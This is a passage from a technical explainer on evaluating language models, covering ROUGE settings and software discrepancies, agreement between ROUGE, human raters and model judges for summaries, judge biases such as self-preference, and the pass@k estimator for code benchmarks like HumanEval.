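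Adding a second reference raises the true summary's score but doesn't put it ahead of the false one. Suppose another person had written "councillors voted the proposal down following protests". Against this text, the true summary scores 0.86 on ROUGE-1 and 0.67 on ROUGE-2. The two summaries tie if the evaluator takes each one's best score over the two references, but if the evaluator takes the mean, the false one still leads on ROUGE-1, by 0.57 to 0.50.

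Lin's software leaves out one reference at a time, takes the best score over the rest, and averages the results. This allows a fair comparison with human summaries that are themselves references. With two references, only one remains each time, so the result is the mean of the two scores.

### Settings and software

An evaluator can raise or lower a ROUGE score without changing the summaries. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, measured this on about 13,000 news articles, using a summariser that copies each article's first three sentences. Scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100.

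| Change from the default settings | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem the words | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove common words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| Don't split the text into sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| *For comparison: average gap between five leading models* | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Stemming alone changes ROUGE-1 scores by about three times the average gap between leading models. Switching to recall also has a large effect, because adding words to a summary can never lower its recall. Recall is reasonable when all summaries are about the same length, as at DUC, but otherwise it favours longer ones. F1 discourages padding, though *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* notes that F1 was chosen without empirical basis.

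The settings can also change how well ROUGE matches human scores, and no setting is always best. In Lin's data, removing common words raised the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human scores from 0.48 to 0.86 on 100-word summaries of several documents from 2001. It lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.49 on ten-word summaries from 2002, although that test had only six systems.

Software also introduces errors into ROUGE scores. Grusky ran 17 packages on the same summaries and compared the results with Lin's original program, ROUGE-1.5.5. All but one produced errors. Without stemming, the popular rouge-score package matched the original on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but with stemming, its ROUGE-1 scores differed for 14% of summaries and its ROUGE-2 scores for 6%. Its ROUGE-L setting differed on 97% or more, while its rougeLsum setting, meant for summaries of several sentences, matched the original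 as long as stemming was off. These percentages count every mismatch, however small. In *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing citation text, changing the package raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points, largely because one package stems by default.

The package that passed every test is a wrapper that runs the original program. It belongs to the library described in *SacreROUGE* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020). The same library contains a reimplementation with the same name that fails on ROUGE-L, so an evaluator needs to check which of the two is running.

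Readers usually can't tell which settings produced a published ROUGE score. Of the 2,834 papers that Grusky reviewed, 5% listed their ROUGE parameters and 20% gave enough detail to repeat the evaluation. An evaluator should therefore score the starting and tuned models with the same script, and rescore any rival model's summaries instead of copying its published score. The report should name the package, its version and the ROUGE variant, and state how the script handles stemming, common words and sentences, and how it combines multiple references.

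### Agreement with human ratings

In Lin's own tests on single-document news summaries from 2002, systems' average ROUGE scores correlated closely with their average human scores, at 0.98 for ROUGE-1 and 0.99 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The correlations were weaker on 100-word summaries of several documents from 2003. With one reference, they were 0.58 for ROUGE-1, 0.69 for ROUGE-2 and 0.50 for ROUGE-L.

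Those human scores measured nearly the same thing as ROUGE. The judges compared each summary with one human-written summary and estimated how much of its content was covered, without scoring readability or whether added statements were true. ROUGE matched human ratings of other qualities less well. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016) cites an analysis of DUC data from 2005 to 2007 in which some systems with high ROUGE scores did not get correspondingly high ratings for their language or for how well they met the request. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found weak to moderate correlations between ROUGE and human ratings for systems that copy sentences from the source.

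*SummEval* (2020) tested many metrics on the same news summaries. Experts rated the output of 16 models from 2017 to 2019 on a scale of 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Each article had 11 references, far more than most datasets offer. At system level, most metrics correlated least with the expert ratings for coherence. Their correlations were low to moderate for relevance and considerably higher for consistency and fluency.

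With only one reference, the ranking depends heavily on who wrote it. *References Matter* added four newer language models to the 16 and ranked all 20 repeatedly, drawing one reference per article at random each time. The average Kendall's $\tau$ between two such rankings was 0.51 for ROUGE-1, 0.56 for ROUGE-2 and 0.62 for ROUGE-L. A $\tau$ of 0.51 means that about a quarter of the 190 pairs of models change order when the references change. For BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, $\tau$ was 0.86, so about 7% of pairs changed order. BERTScore, which compares words by their learned representations, was as stable with one reference as ROUGE was with five to ten.

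The problem is less serious when the format allows little variation. On DUC headlines of at most 75 characters, rankings of four models by ROUGE-1 had an average $\tau$ of 0.99.

A single summary's ROUGE score can depend heavily on the reference. When *References Matter* scored each human-written news summary against the others for the same article, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores were about 35 points apart on average. Scores for summaries by different models were less than 20 points apart. A low score on one document may therefore mean only that the reference's writer chose other words or other facts. This is consistent with the weak or absent item-level correlations in the same paper. The correlations were even lower on GUMSum, a set of documents from 12 genres summarised by recent language models, and adding references there did not help.

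Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *LLM-ReSum*, testing 14 metrics on seven datasets. These are their Kendall correlations for ROUGE-L.

| Summaries of | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence or clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Scientific papers | 0.39 | 0.33 | |
| Government reports | −0.06 | 0.55 | |
| Reddit posts | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
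| News (QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.30 | | |
| News (QAGS, XSum) | −0.02 | | |
| Patents | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The rows are hard to compare because some correlations appear to be calculated over single summaries and others over whole systems. Each QAGS dataset has summaries from one model, so its correlation must be over single summaries. The Reddit correlations probably are too, because they are small but highly significant. The values in the first three rows are consistent with rankings of 16 or 12 whole systems. With 12 systems, a correlation of 0.39 is compatible with no relationship. The patent results cover only six models, and none of their ROUGE correlations is statistically significant, so they only weakly support Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that word overlap works well where exact terminology matters.

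Nguyen and colleagues describe their evaluation as reference-free, and their patent data has no reference summaries, so their ROUGE scores probably measure overlap with the source document. If so, a positive correlation with accuracy is unsurprising, because a sentence copied from the source is usually faithful to it. The correlation would not show that overlap with a reference detects errors.

Their conclusion that overlap metrics fail on long documents is also too broad for ROUGE. The clearest failure is the −0.61 for accuracy on scientific papers from BLEU, an overlap metric developed for machine translation. On coverage of government reports, ROUGE-L's 0.55 was close to 0.58, the best result of any conventional metric. It is safer to conclude that ROUGE sometimes tracks which content a system includes, but is a poor guide to coherence and unreliable for accuracy.

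### After preference tuning

Preference tuning makes these faults matter more. A model trained to imitate a dataset's reference summaries learns their length, phrasing and usual choice of facts, all of which raise its ROUGE score. Tuning then moves the model towards what readers like. If that differs from the references, the score can fall as the summaries get better.

Length alone can raise a summary's ROUGE recall while lowering its F1. Suppose a reference has 50 words and the starting model's 50-word summary matches 25 of them, for an F1 of 0.50. The tuned model writes 75 words, adding correct details that the reference left out, and matches 28. Recall rises from 0.50 to 0.56, but precision falls to 0.37 and F1 to 0.45. An evaluator using recall could therefore report a gain, while one using F1 could report a loss.

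In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that ROUGE became worse at predicting which summaries people preferred as their models improved. When people compared two summaries from models trained only on reference summaries, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from the preference-tuned model, this fell to about 50%, or chance level.

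The same researchers tested ROUGE as a way of selecting summaries, using it for best-of-n sampling and having people judge the results. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a lower level, than selecting by a reward model trained on human comparisons. The reward model had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of judgement that decided the test, but ROUGE could use the reference summary, which the reward model did not have.

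*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found that people preferred summaries GPT-3 wrote from a prompt to those written by models fine-tuned on news datasets, although GPT-3's summaries had lower ROUGE scores. Only the fine-tuned models had been trained on the datasets' style, so part of the ROUGE gap reflected how closely the summaries matched that style.

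The references may be worse than the summaries being evaluated. In the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, they are bullet-point highlights from news websites. *References Matter* scored these highlights against ten human-written summaries of the same articles, and on overlap metrics the highlights did worse than the models' summaries in all but one case. An exact copy of the reference gets the maximum ROUGE score, so a summary that improves on a poor reference loses points.

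ROUGE does not rank strong models reliably. On GUMSum, three raters picked the best and worst of nine summaries for each document. They picked Claude 3.5's as the best most often (17% of the time) and as the worst least often (3%), while they picked Llama 3's as the worst 20% of the time. Among the four models compared, ROUGE-1 ranked GPT-4o first, but ROUGE-2 ranked Llama 3 first and Claude last. The four ROUGE-2 scores were within 1.3 points of each other, and 48 documents are too few to establish the models' true order. Still, a developer who chose between these models by ROUGE-2 would have picked Llama 3, the one whose summaries the raters most often picked as the worst.

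Some early work on reinforcement learning for summarisation used ROUGE as the reward, so a higher ROUGE score after that training is weak evidence that the summaries improved.

### What ROUGE can still catch

ROUGE takes very little compute, so it suits automatic checks on every training checkpoint. It is most useful for detecting faults that change many words at once.

To detect copying, the evaluator compares the summary with the source document and calculates precision for longer sequences, such as the share of the summary's four-word runs that also occur in the source. A sharp rise after tuning means the model has started to copy passages instead of summarising them. In Nguyen and colleagues' patent data, three of the six models copied long phrases or whole sentences. These three had high ROUGE scores, but people rated their summaries low for clarity.

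Human-written summaries of SummEval's articles had an average ROUGE-L of only 28.5 out of 100 when scored against other people's summaries, so a model that averages 80 on similar material has probably seen the references in training.

Truncation shows up as a gap between precision and recall. If the output limit cuts off "the council rejected the plan after protests" after three words, precision against the same reference is still 1 but recall drops to 0.43. F1 is 0.6, but many other faults could produce the same score, so the evaluator should record precision and recall as well as F1.

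A ROUGE floor helps identify broken checkpoints. *References Matter* obtained one by scoring a summary of a different, randomly chosen article. A checkpoint that scores near this floor may be writing in the wrong language, returning empty text or mixing up its documents. A smaller drop in F1 may reflect only a change in length if the summaries have become longer and recall is steady, but if precision and recall fall together, someone should read a sample of the outputs before paying people to rate them.

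## Rating summaries with people and with model judges

A rater who has the source text can see that a summary gives the wrong month or leaves out the main point. Measuring word overlap with a reference summary doesn't reliably reveal such faults. But whether raters notice them depends on their task. Someone who only has to pick the better of two summaries may not read the source closely.

### What human raters do

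When people rate summaries by dimension, they score each quality separately, often from 1 to 5. The definitions have changed little. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) use almost the same wording for summaries of forum posts. A summary is *coherent* if it is easy to understand on its own and *accurate* if its facts match the post. It has good *coverage* if it includes the important information and suits the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice. Raters need the post to score accuracy and coverage, but not coherence.

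The same label can mean different things in different rating guidelines. In the guidelines of *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), good coverage also requires everything in the summary to be important. Padding a summary therefore lowers its coverage score under the guidelines for books, but not under those for forum posts. Scoring conciseness separately avoids this confusion.

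In a pairwise comparison, raters read two summaries of the same text and choose the better one. This is quick, and it produces the same kind of label that preference tuning uses. But a single verdict doesn't show why the rater chose that summary, so the evaluator can't tell if the rater forgave a wrong date because the sentence read well.

Checking a summary's claims is the slowest way to rate it. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had raters check each sentence of a summary for factual errors, then mark which items from a list of key facts the summary contained. They used these ratings to calculate faithfulness (the percentage of the summary's sentences without a factual error), completeness (the percentage of key facts that the summary contains) and conciseness (the percentage of the summary's sentences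 that contain a key fact).

Suppose a news report has five key facts: Mill Lane bridge will close, the closure starts on 3 March, it lasts until June, the supports have cracks, and buses will take another route. A model summarises the report as "Mill Lane bridge will close on 3 May. Engineers found cracks in its supports. The bridge opened in 1931." The report mentions the 1931 opening, but that isn't a key fact.

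| Version of the summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% | 2/3 = 67% |
| With three more true but trivial sentences | 5/6 = 83% | 2/5 = 40% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Only the sentence about cracks | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% | 1/1 = 100% |

Padding the summary raises its faithfulness to 83% even though the wrong date remains, and deleting most of the content raises it to 100%. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the summary's completeness and how many errors it contains.

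Omission was a larger problem than unfaithfulness in Min and colleagues' data. Six large models from 2024 averaged between 84% and 89% for faithfulness in English, but their summaries contained only 37% to 55% of the key facts. However, models largely decided which facts counted as key, because GPT-4o drafted the list from the source and three models voted on each item.

### How far raters agree

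Stiennon and colleagues built a website on which labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post and recorded which was better and how confident they were. The researchers judged some of the same pairs themselves. To measure how often they agreed with the labellers, they ignored the confidence ratings and left out pairs on which either the labeller or the researcher had no preference, so random choices would agree half the time.

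| Who judged | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller and a researcher | Training data for the reward model | 73% |
| Two researchers | Two summaries from the same preference-tuned model | about 65% |
| Two researchers | A supervised model's summary and a human reference | about 80% |
| Two researchers, after discussion | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

If each summary in a pair is equally likely to win, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and 65% to a kappa of 0.30. The high agreement after discussion suggests that many disagreements arise because one person has missed something, although people may also give way to a colleague. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers with the poorest agreement didn't improve the reward model. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* adopted some of their quality controls. Often a second labeller commented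 in detail on the first one's work, and the first could reply.

With more than two raters, many studies report *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Min and colleagues, with three raters per item, report an alpha of 0.79 for matching key facts and 0.58 for finding factual errors. They call both values very high, but at 0.58 the raters disagreed 42% as much as expected by chance. Agreement on errors was highest for news (0.67) and lowest for medical papers (0.46).

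*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas between 0.70 and 0.84 for scores on four dimensions. The alphas are this high partly because the researchers selected raters who agreed. Candidates scored 20 sets of summaries, and only 167 of 787 matched an expert's scores closely enough on every dimension to pass. The researchers later excluded anyone whose scores drifted too far from the others'. This is a sensible way to get careful work, but it makes the alphas weak evidence of how much ordinary readers would agree.

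Showing raters a model's verdict can raise their agreement by leading them to accept the same errors. In UniSumEval, raters saw one model's verdict on each sentence. For a newer benchmark, Min and colleagues instead showed raters one model's argument that the sentence was faithful, another's argument that it was not, and a third model's review of both. Two experts then relabelled 624 sentences from each benchmark. The balanced accuracy of the raters' labels (the average of the accuracy on faithful sentences and on unfaithful ones) was 80% for UniSumEval and 93% for the newer benchmark. In UniSumEval, 95% of the wrong labels matched the model's verdict.

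### Judges that score by dimension

G-Eval, a method from 2023, has a model judge score summaries much as human raters do. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, describe it as a combination of chain-of-thought prompting and form-filling. The judge works through the evaluation in writing, then fills in a score for the quality being rated. If the software exposes the probability $p(s)$ of each score $s$, an evaluator can use the probability-weighted average, $\sum_s s\,p(s)$, instead of the most likely score. A summary that gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4 then scores 4.4, which distinguishes it from one that is certain to get a 4.

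How closely a model judge matches people depends on the quality being rated, the language and the kind of text. Min and colleagues tested four judges on summaries of texts from six domains, including news, medical papers and meetings. They correlated the judges' percentage scores for each summary with those from human labels.

| Judge | English: faithfulness | English: completeness | English: conciseness | Chinese: faithfulness | Chinese: completeness | Chinese: conciseness |
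|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

All four judges did worse on faithfulness in Chinese than in English. The best judge differs from column to column, so the one with the highest average may be poor at rating the quality that matters. The paper summarises variation between domains in a stability score, which ranges from 86 to 88 in English and from 75 to 86 in Chinese. The score appears to be 100 minus the percentage variation, which would mean that a judge's correlation typically varied between domains by 12% to 25% of its average.

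These figures are probably higher than they would be for strong models alone, because some of the summaries come from mT5, an older model that averaged only 12% for faithfulness in English. System-level correlations over a varied set of models have the same problem.

Even the numbers on the scale can matter. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small model judges score the coherence of SummEval's news summaries on five-level scales starting at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with human scores.

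| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B with contrastive decoding | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The judges seem biased towards particular digits. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models tended to answer 4, the middle of the scale, while the smaller Qwen models tended to answer 2, the worst score. Contrastive decoding reduces this bias by subtracting part of a smaller related model's log-probabilities from the judge's own. Both models are biased towards the same digits, so the subtraction partly cancels the bias. The method needs access to the probabilities, and Fujinuma tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in current commercial judges is unknown.

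### The judged win rate on Reddit posts

Many preference-tuning papers report a win rate against reference summaries from TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read"), a dataset of Reddit posts that the posters summarised themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) used this measure to test DPO, a direct method of preference tuning. GPT-4 received the post, the model's summary and the reference, with the two summaries in random order. It wrote one sentence comparing them, then answered "A" or "B", and could not declare a tie. At temperature 0, the DPO model's summaries beat the references in about 61% of comparisons, while those from a model tuned with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, did so in 57%.

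Those figures depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 which summary better captured the most important points, it preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They therefore wrote a second prompt that told it to penalise irrelevant details and added, "A good summary is both precise and concise."

To choose between the prompts, they had volunteers compare summaries from three models, including the starting model, with those from the PPO model at temperature 0.

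| | DPO | Starting model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate from people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate from GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate from GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 and people agree, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 and people agree, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | not measured | 87% |

When a model judges the summaries, DPO loses to PPO with the simple prompt but wins with the concise prompt, as it does with human raters. PPO's repetition in one example helps to explain the difference. The original post is from a teenager asking how to make up for being ungrateful to his parents. The question of what he can do for them appears three times in a single sentence of PPO's summary, but only once in DPO's. The concise prompt gives the judge a reason to penalise this repetition.

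The concise prompt brought GPT-4's win rate for the DPO model closer to the human figure, but agreement on individual pairs fell from 70% to 67%. That drop may be chance, but this is another case in which a judge's win rate and its agreement on individual pairs did not improve together. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as two people agreed with each other, yet its win rate for the starting model under the concise prompt was 11 points below the human figure.

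This error affects the estimated gain from tuning. The DPO model's win rate was 15 points higher than the starting model's when people judged the summaries, 20 points higher when GPT-4 judged them with the simple prompt, and 22 points higher with the concise prompt. GPT-4 may therefore have overstated the gain. The paper lists 272 respondents for DPO and 122 for the starting model, though it probably means judgments rather than people. With samples of that size, the 15-point figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

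The check also wouldn't have revealed any bias GPT-4 had towards machine-written text, because it only compared summaries from two models. The headline 61% came from comparing a model's summaries with human ones.

Later papers differ in which prompt they use. *β-DPO* (2024) uses the simple wording, while *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) copies the concise one. GPT-4 win rates from two papers may therefore not be comparable even when both use the same Reddit posts, and readers have to look for the prompt in the appendix.

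### A preference for machine-written summaries

Fang and colleagues compared human summaries with machine ones, using nine model judges of about 1 to 12 billion parameters. They took 562 news stories and how-to articles that had human summaries of 95 to 105 words, and had five models write summaries of about 100 words. Each judge saw pairs of summaries in both orders and chose the better one. If its choice changed with the order, the result counted as a tie. The full experiment produced over 94,000 judgments.

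For each machine summary, the researchers averaged four measures of overlap with the human summary, two from ROUGE and two from BLEU. Few machine summaries overlapped heavily with the human summary, so the researchers also had models rephrase human summaries while keeping the long phrases. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest judge chose the machine summary more often as overlap fell, even when the summary came from a model with only 1 billion parameters. When overlap was high, the judges more often chose by position, favouring the first or last summary.

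Some of this pattern would appear without any bias. A judge has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical summaries, so clear preferences should become more common as the texts diverge. But if the human and machine summaries were equally good, choices of the human one should also have increased, and they hardly did. The study has no human ratings of the same pairs, so some of the machine summaries may have been better. This is plausible for the news stories, whose references are website highlights that scored poorly against other human summaries. The prompt also asked for the best summary without giving any criteria.

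Tuning may move a model's summaries away from the references' wording. If a small judge model favours summaries that overlap less with the references, it could then give the tuned model a higher win rate even if the new summaries were no better. Evaluators can easily check for this by splitting the judged pairs by ROUGE score to see whether the gain comes mainly from pairs with little overlap, then having people compare a sample of those pairs.

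Judges can also favour their own summaries. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other judges did, but Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower. Liu and colleagues had five newer models judge each other's summaries, and calculated the scores with and without each model's judgments of its own summaries. Without self-judgments, human summaries scored 0.49 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's for faithfulness on a five-point scale. With them, the gap fell to 0.26. For one judge in five to change the average that much, Opus 4.6 must have rated its own summaries about 1.1 points more favourably than the other judges did.

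The same calculation for all five models gives an average self-preference of about 0.7 points for faithfulness and 0.3 to 0.4 points for the other qualities. The larger shift in faithfulness is a good reason not to let a model check its own summaries for errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-preference is most visible on coherence and conciseness, because only there did it change whether the human or the model came out ahead, but it did so because the gaps between the two were already small.

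### When people prefer the human summary

The main experiment of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers to be explained to the public, groups of news articles, recorded scientific talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three people scored and ranked all six summaries without knowing that one was human. The human summaries had win rates of 66% to 90% against the five models. When the models judged the summaries for 11,499 sources, leaving out each model's judgments of its own summaries, the human win rates were 70% to 95%.

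The human summaries' advantage was in their content. In a smaller experiment with 120 sources, people preferred the human summary to the models' 71% of the time for informativeness and 68% for faithfulness, but only 42% for coherence and 49% for conciseness. Model judges also scored human summaries clearly higher on content, but their scores for form differed little. Their average gap in coherence ranged from 0.15 points in favour of the human summary to 0.12 in favour of the model's. In this study, people were more impressed by fluency than the model judges were. People rated GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points above the human summaries for coherence, whereas the judges rated GPT-5.4 level with them.

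Earlier studies had reached the opposite result. According to Liu and colleagues, Pu and colleagues (2023) found that raters preferred model summaries and concluded that conventional summarisation research was no longer necessary. Liu and colleagues suggest that raters in such studies rewarded fluency because they gave only one overall preference. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' own win rates also come from an overall ranking. Scoring four separate qualities may have made their raters pay more attention to content.

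Who wrote the references is probably a larger part of the explanation. Editors wrote the synopses of the novels, the EU publishes official summaries of its laws, and the references for the talks were the abstracts of the papers. Older comparisons often used the highlights from news websites. According to Liu and colleagues, when Tianyi Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired freelance writers to summarise news articles, raters found the models' summaries broadly comparable with the freelancers'. Better references can therefore remove a model's lead even when the model hasn't changed.

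Summaries don't have to be written by professionals to beat the models, however. Liu and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. On informativeness and faithfulness, the new summaries beat the models by 0.03 to 0.09 points more than the original references did. With only 24 summaries per dataset, the increase could be due to chance, but the crowd workers did no worse than the original writers. This result also makes it less likely that the human advantage depends on something peculiar to the published references.

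The sources were also harder to summarise than ordinary news stories. Among the research papers, the judges rated human summaries 0.18 points higher than the model's for informativeness on the shortest third and 0.54 points higher on the longest. For faithfulness, the gap grew from 0.26 to 0.57 points. A model can therefore match people on short news articles and still fall behind on long documents.

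A win rate against references therefore depends as much on the references as on the model. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model won 61% of comparisons with Reddit users' summaries but only 36% with the reference summaries of news articles. The gap may come from the references, but the model had learned from Reddit posts, so it may also have written worse news summaries. The two percentages can't distinguish between these explanations. As in dialogue, comparing the tuned model with its starting model measures the gain from tuning more clearly.

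### Checking claims automatically

A summary can get a high overall rating for its fluency, length or machine-like phrasing even when it omits or distorts facts. Controlling for length, as in dialogue evaluation, addresses only the length bias. Claim checking is less affected by all three biases because each verdict concerns a single fact.

Automatic checkers split a summary into short claims, look for evidence and report the share of claims that the evidence supports. Liu and colleagues used FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore, which don't all count the same claims. SAFE leaves out irrelevant facts, and VeriScore ignores opinions and other unverifiable statements. The same summaries can therefore get different scores from different checkers.

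Whether human or model summaries score higher can depend on the evidence used to check them. With the source document and web pages as evidence, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on average. With only the source, they still led by about 0.06 on four datasets, but on the research papers they scored 0.69 against the models' average of 0.74, probably because the human writers had added background for general readers that was true but absent from the paper. Strictly, only the source-only score measures faithfulness, while the other measures whether the claims are true. The source-only score is the right one for a summary of a contract, but the other may be the right one for a popular article about a discovery.

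All four checkers ran on GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models being evaluated. In the source-only test, GPT-5.4 had the highest score on four of the five datasets, by margins of 0.001 to 0.007. Such small leads could easily come from self-preference. The agreement between the four checkers is also less reassuring than it looks, because they may all make the same GPT-5.4 mistakes.

In recent studies, model judges agree only moderately with people about the faithfulness of summaries. In the 2025 benchmark by Min and colleagues, their correlation with human labels was between 0.55 and 0.67 in English and between 0.41 and 0.59 in Chinese. In a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, five model judges matched the human majority on which of two summaries was more faithful in 73% to 83% of cases. Ties probably lowered that range, since without ties the judges' rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.74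 would correspond to 83% to 87% agreement. These figures measure judgements of whole summaries, not how often a checker labels a single claim correctly.

That share matters because most claims in a good summary are supported, so false alarms can outnumber real errors. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. It flags 13.5% of all claims, and 70% of its flags are false alarms. If tuning cuts the true rate of unsupported claims from 5% to 2%, the flagged share falls only to 11.4%, a drop of 2.1 points instead of 3. The flagged share could fall by that much with no real improvement if the tuned model's phrasing were easier for the checker to match with the source.

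As with a dialogue judge, to correct the two rates the evaluator needs human labels for both the starting and the tuned model's outputs. People should label a random sample of each model's claims using only the source. The sample must include claims the checker passed, because labelling only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but no missed errors. The report should give the number of unsupported claims per summary alongside completeness and average length, so that a model can't appear more faithful just by adding safe sentences or leaving out difficult facts.

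## Computing pass@k on held-out tests

Running a program against tests checks it without relying on human preferences, but the pass@k score still depends on how many programs the evaluator samples, how random the sampling is, and whether the problems were in the model's training data.

### From a prompt to a verdict

The usual procedure comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI released with its code model Codex and described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each prompt gives a function's name, its inputs and a short description of what it should do. The model writes the body, and sampling stops when it begins something else, such as a second function. The evaluator's software then runs the program on the problem's tests, which average 7.7 per problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

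Generated code can delete files or contact other machines, so it needs to run in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the host computer and the network. It also needs a time limit, because some programs never finish, and this limit affects the score. On the introductory problems of APPS, a harder benchmark, Codex solved 25.0% with 1,000 samples per problem and a limit of three seconds per program. Counting programs that failed only by running out of time as correct raised this to 27.8%.

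The software must also find the code in the model's response. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked some models to return code inside JSON, a structured data format. The line breaks were often doubly escaped, and pass rates fell almost to zero unless the software corrected this. The prompt also affects the score. Combining a request for JSON, an expert persona and a statement that the task was important lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 12.2 percentage points more than the separate effects would predict. The starting and tuned models therefore need the same prompt, and someone should read a sample of the failures before attributing them to the model.

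The share of tests a program passes is a poor measure of how close it is to correct, although giving credit for that share would be less harsh than requiring every test to pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that a crude shortcut can pass most tests while a program that needs only a small fix can fail many.

### Why text overlap doesn't work for code

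Before HumanEval, researchers mostly scored generated code by its similarity to a reference program, often with BLEU. Like ROUGE, this measures textual overlap, which is an even less reliable sign of quality in code than in summaries. If a function should add 1 to every number in a list, changing the plus sign to a minus barely changes the text but makes every answer wrong. A correct version that uses a loop instead of a one-line expression may share very little text with the reference.

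Chen and colleagues compared BLEU scores for correct and incorrect Codex programs. The distributions overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. A rise in BLEU after tuning would therefore be weak evidence that more programs work.

### Deriving the estimator

A reliable way to estimate pass@k is to sample $n > k$ programs per problem, count the $c$ that pass, and compute the probability that a random draw of $k$ from those $n$ includes at least one that passes. This is less noisy than sampling only $k$ programs and recording whether any of them passes, because that method scores each problem as either 0 or 1.

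There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to draw k programs from n. A draw fails only if all k come from the $n-c$ programs that didn't pass, and there are $\binom{n-c}{k}$ such draws. So for one problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. If fewer than k programs failed, every draw includes a success and the estimate is 1.

With $n=10$ programs, of which $c=3$ pass, 21 of the 252 possible draws of $k=5$ contain no passing program, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. The binomial coefficients become very large when $n$ is in the hundreds, so software multiplies the chances of successive failures instead. In this example, 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 gives the same 21/252.

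A tempting shortcut is to estimate the success rate as $c/n$ and plug it into $1-(1-c/n)^k$.

| k | Counting draws | Plug-in formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.510 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.942 |

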